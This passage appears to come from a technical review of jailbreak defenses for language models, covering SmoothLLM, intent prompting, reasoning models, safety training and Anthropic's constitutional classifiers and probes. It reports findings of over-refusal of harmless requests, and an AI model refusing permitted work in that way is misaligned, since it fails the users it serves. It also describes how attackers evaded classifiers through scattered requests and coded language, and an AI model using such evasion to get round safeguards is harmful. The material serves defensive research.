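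The repair recovers most of the quality that SmoothLLM loses. On the instruction-following benchmark, Qwen2.5 scored 58.0% with the repair, compared with 61.6% without a defense and 31.3% under SmoothLLM. Refining PAIR's prompts against the repaired version raised PAIR's success rate by at most 4 points. But ten copies take 11 times as long as one. Lin and colleagues also tested no model more capable than GPT-3.5, so the results do not show how the defense would work on current leading models.

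### Asking the model to reason about intent

A simpler approach is to tell the model to think about a prompt's purpose before answering. Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, tested two such instructions against their own meaning-based attack. The first has the model break the prompt into parts, identify the intent and refuse if it is malicious. The second has it reason backward from possible answers to the harm they could enable.

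The table shows average attack success rates over three sets of 50 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if both GPT-4 and a human judged the answer harmful.

| Model | No defense | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM | Identify intent | Reason backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 36% | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 38% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 58% | 47% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
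| Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 42% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 53% | not tested | 0% | 1% |

SmoothLLM protected Gemma-2-9B less than any other model in the table, but with the instruction to identify intent, Gemma-2-9B blocked every attack. It also read damaged text better than Llama-3.1-8B in the typo tests by Zhu and colleagues. GPT-4o, the most capable model in the table, had the highest attack success rate without a defense and one of the lowest with the intent instruction.

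One would expect this pattern if understanding helped the defender, but the evidence comes from only five models from four developers. Without a defense, the attack worked about 8 to 12 points more often on the larger model of each family. Sachdeva and colleagues tested the instructions only on GPT-4o and the smaller open models, so these results do not establish whether the instructions would close the gap within a family. There is no SmoothLLM result for GPT-4o because Microsoft's Azure service rejected the perturbed prompts.

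Prompted reasoning also has a structural weakness, because the model processes the defender's instruction and the attack together. According to *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), asking a model to analyze intent works poorly against complex jailbreaks that override earlier instructions or force the model into a role. The tests used Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Training can make the habit less dependent on the prompt. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote analyses of the intent behind harmful and harmless prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned models to write such an analysis before answering. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) more directly trains a model to respond to a jailbreak as it responds to the plain request inside, using 100 harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them. This builds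 the tuned summarizer's function into the model, so the defense doesn't have to shorten honest users' prompts.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which gives them more chance to notice a harmful request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. In many cases the attack success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer, although there were important exceptions.

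In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more inference-time compute can make smaller open models more robust too. But when attackers could access the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. This matters to anyone who runs an open model and shows its reasoning to users.

Models often stay strongly biased toward their initial decision to refuse or comply, even when parts of their reasoning look deliberative, according to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, and that model size does not explain the difference. These findings may help explain why thinking made some small Qwen3 models less safe in Latif and colleagues' tests.

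Developers can also train the reasoning itself to be safer. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Some use supervised fine-tuning on example answers and others use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. TAP, like PAIR, repeatedly rewrites a prompt in fluent language. The attack success rates were:

| Training method | PAIR | TAP | GCG suffixes |
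|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 30% | 14% | 8% |
| DeShortcut-Align, fine-tuning | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| STAR-1 | 16% | 8% | 16% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 6% | 2% | 11% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| DeShortcut-Align, reinforcement learning | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Both models trained with reinforcement learning refused fluent attacks more reliably than gibberish suffixes. SmoothLLM shows the opposite pattern, so the two kinds of defense could complement each other. *SAVeR²* (2026), another method for training safety reasoning, reports that the same three attacks had an average success rate of 2.7%, compared with 6.3% against RealSafe-R1.

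Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often. In *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), researchers trained models on trick questions with reasoning traps, then added ordinary safety training. The models resisted jailbreaks better in most settings and largely kept their reasoning performance, but they refused more harmless requests.

More capable models may also be harder to attack in general. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that a given attacking model was less successful against more capable targets. The exceptions were four early Llama models, which were unusually robust.

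### Trained classifiers

A classifier can be separate from the model it protects, so it does not have to be helpful and cautious at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic in which one classifier screens the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. If the second classifier detects harm, it stops the answer partway through.

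The classifiers are language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples of content that a written set of rules permits or forbids. Anthropic varied the examples through paraphrasing, translation and known jailbreak techniques. This training teaches the classifiers to recognize the same content in different forms, whereas perturbation defenses alter prompts to try to break attacks.

Paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a field. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, lowered the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more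 noticeably for questions about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers from five sizes of Claude model on the same amount of data. At the same false alarm rate, larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also shrank with size. These gains come from a more capable classifier, so a developer benefits only by improving the classifier along with the model it protects.

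Attackers responded by disguising the content from the classifiers, such as by scattering a request through a longer text or having the model answer in coded language. These disguises made the model less useful. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. A more capable model would presumably lose less accuracy, so classifiers could also become less effective as models improve, if the protected model can read a disguise that the classifier cannot.

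Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this with classifiers that read each answer together with the prompt. Their final system also uses a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the protected model's internal activations:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe can draw on what the protected model has already worked out about a disguised prompt. It also costs almost nothing, because the model computes the activations anyway. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

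The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In the comparison below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
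|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of turning up one or none. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A system covering every kind of harmful request would have to draw many more difficult boundaries, and its refusal rate could be much higher.

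### Keeping perturbation as one layer

Perturbation can still be useful against automatically generated suffixes. Some reasoning models are weakest against this kind of attack, and two altered copies of the prompt are often enough to stop it. An operator can add this defense to a model without any training, whereas classifiers like Anthropic's require data, expertise and continued testing.

A perplexity filter takes less compute than a perturbation defense like SmoothLLM, because it only has to score the prompt, not generate several answers. In tests by Lin and colleagues, such a filter stopped every GCG suffix on three open models and lowered instruction-following scores by at most 0.6 points. Perturbation is therefore most useful as a backup for suffixes that look ordinary enough to pass the filter.

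The main objection is that perturbation can make a model less safe, as may have happened to Phi-4 under SmoothLLM in the August 2026 audit. This risk depends partly on which answer the wrapper returns. SmoothLLM, paraphrasing and retokenization can all return an answer to an altered prompt even when the model would have refused the original.

Random dropping avoids this problem because it stops as soon as the model refuses the original prompt. The altered copies can only block an answer, so the defense cannot turn a refusal into harmful help. An operator could apply the same rule to other perturbations. The defense would still block some harmless prompts by mistake, but it would no longer introduce new jailbreaks.

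### Testing a defense before using it

An operator should test a defense on the model it will protect, with the same system prompt and settings, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Results from Vicuna or Llama 2 don't reliably predict how well the defense will work on a newer model, even one of the same size.

Pratap and colleagues recommend first writing down what must be true of an attack for the defense to work, as they did in their audit. An operator can then see, for example, that SmoothLLM's guarantee does not cover many meaning-based attacks before running anything.

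They also suggest checking whether the number of copies is large enough to support a guarantee. If the model refuses all *N* copies, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate is 0.025^(1/*N*), which is 48% for five copies and 54% for six. Five unanimous refusals are therefore too few to establish, at this level of confidence, that the model would refuse most altered copies.

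The test prompts should include meaning-based attacks as well as suffixes, and at least one attack spread over several turns, since results on single prompts did not predict how the audited models handled conversations. If the model already refuses every test prompt, the operator needs harder attacks to find out whether the defense helps. The test should also include legitimate requests, especially on sensitive subjects such as medicine and chemistry, where false refusals are most likely.

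The operator should send each prompt to the model with and without the defense and count changes in both directions. If, out of 100 attacks, the defense blocks 12 that would have succeeded but lets through 12 that the model would have refused, the attack success rate stays the same. The operator needs the separate counts to see that the defense is causing jailbreaks. Sending the unaltered prompts twice shows how many answers change without any defense, which helps separate the defense's effect from ordinary variation.
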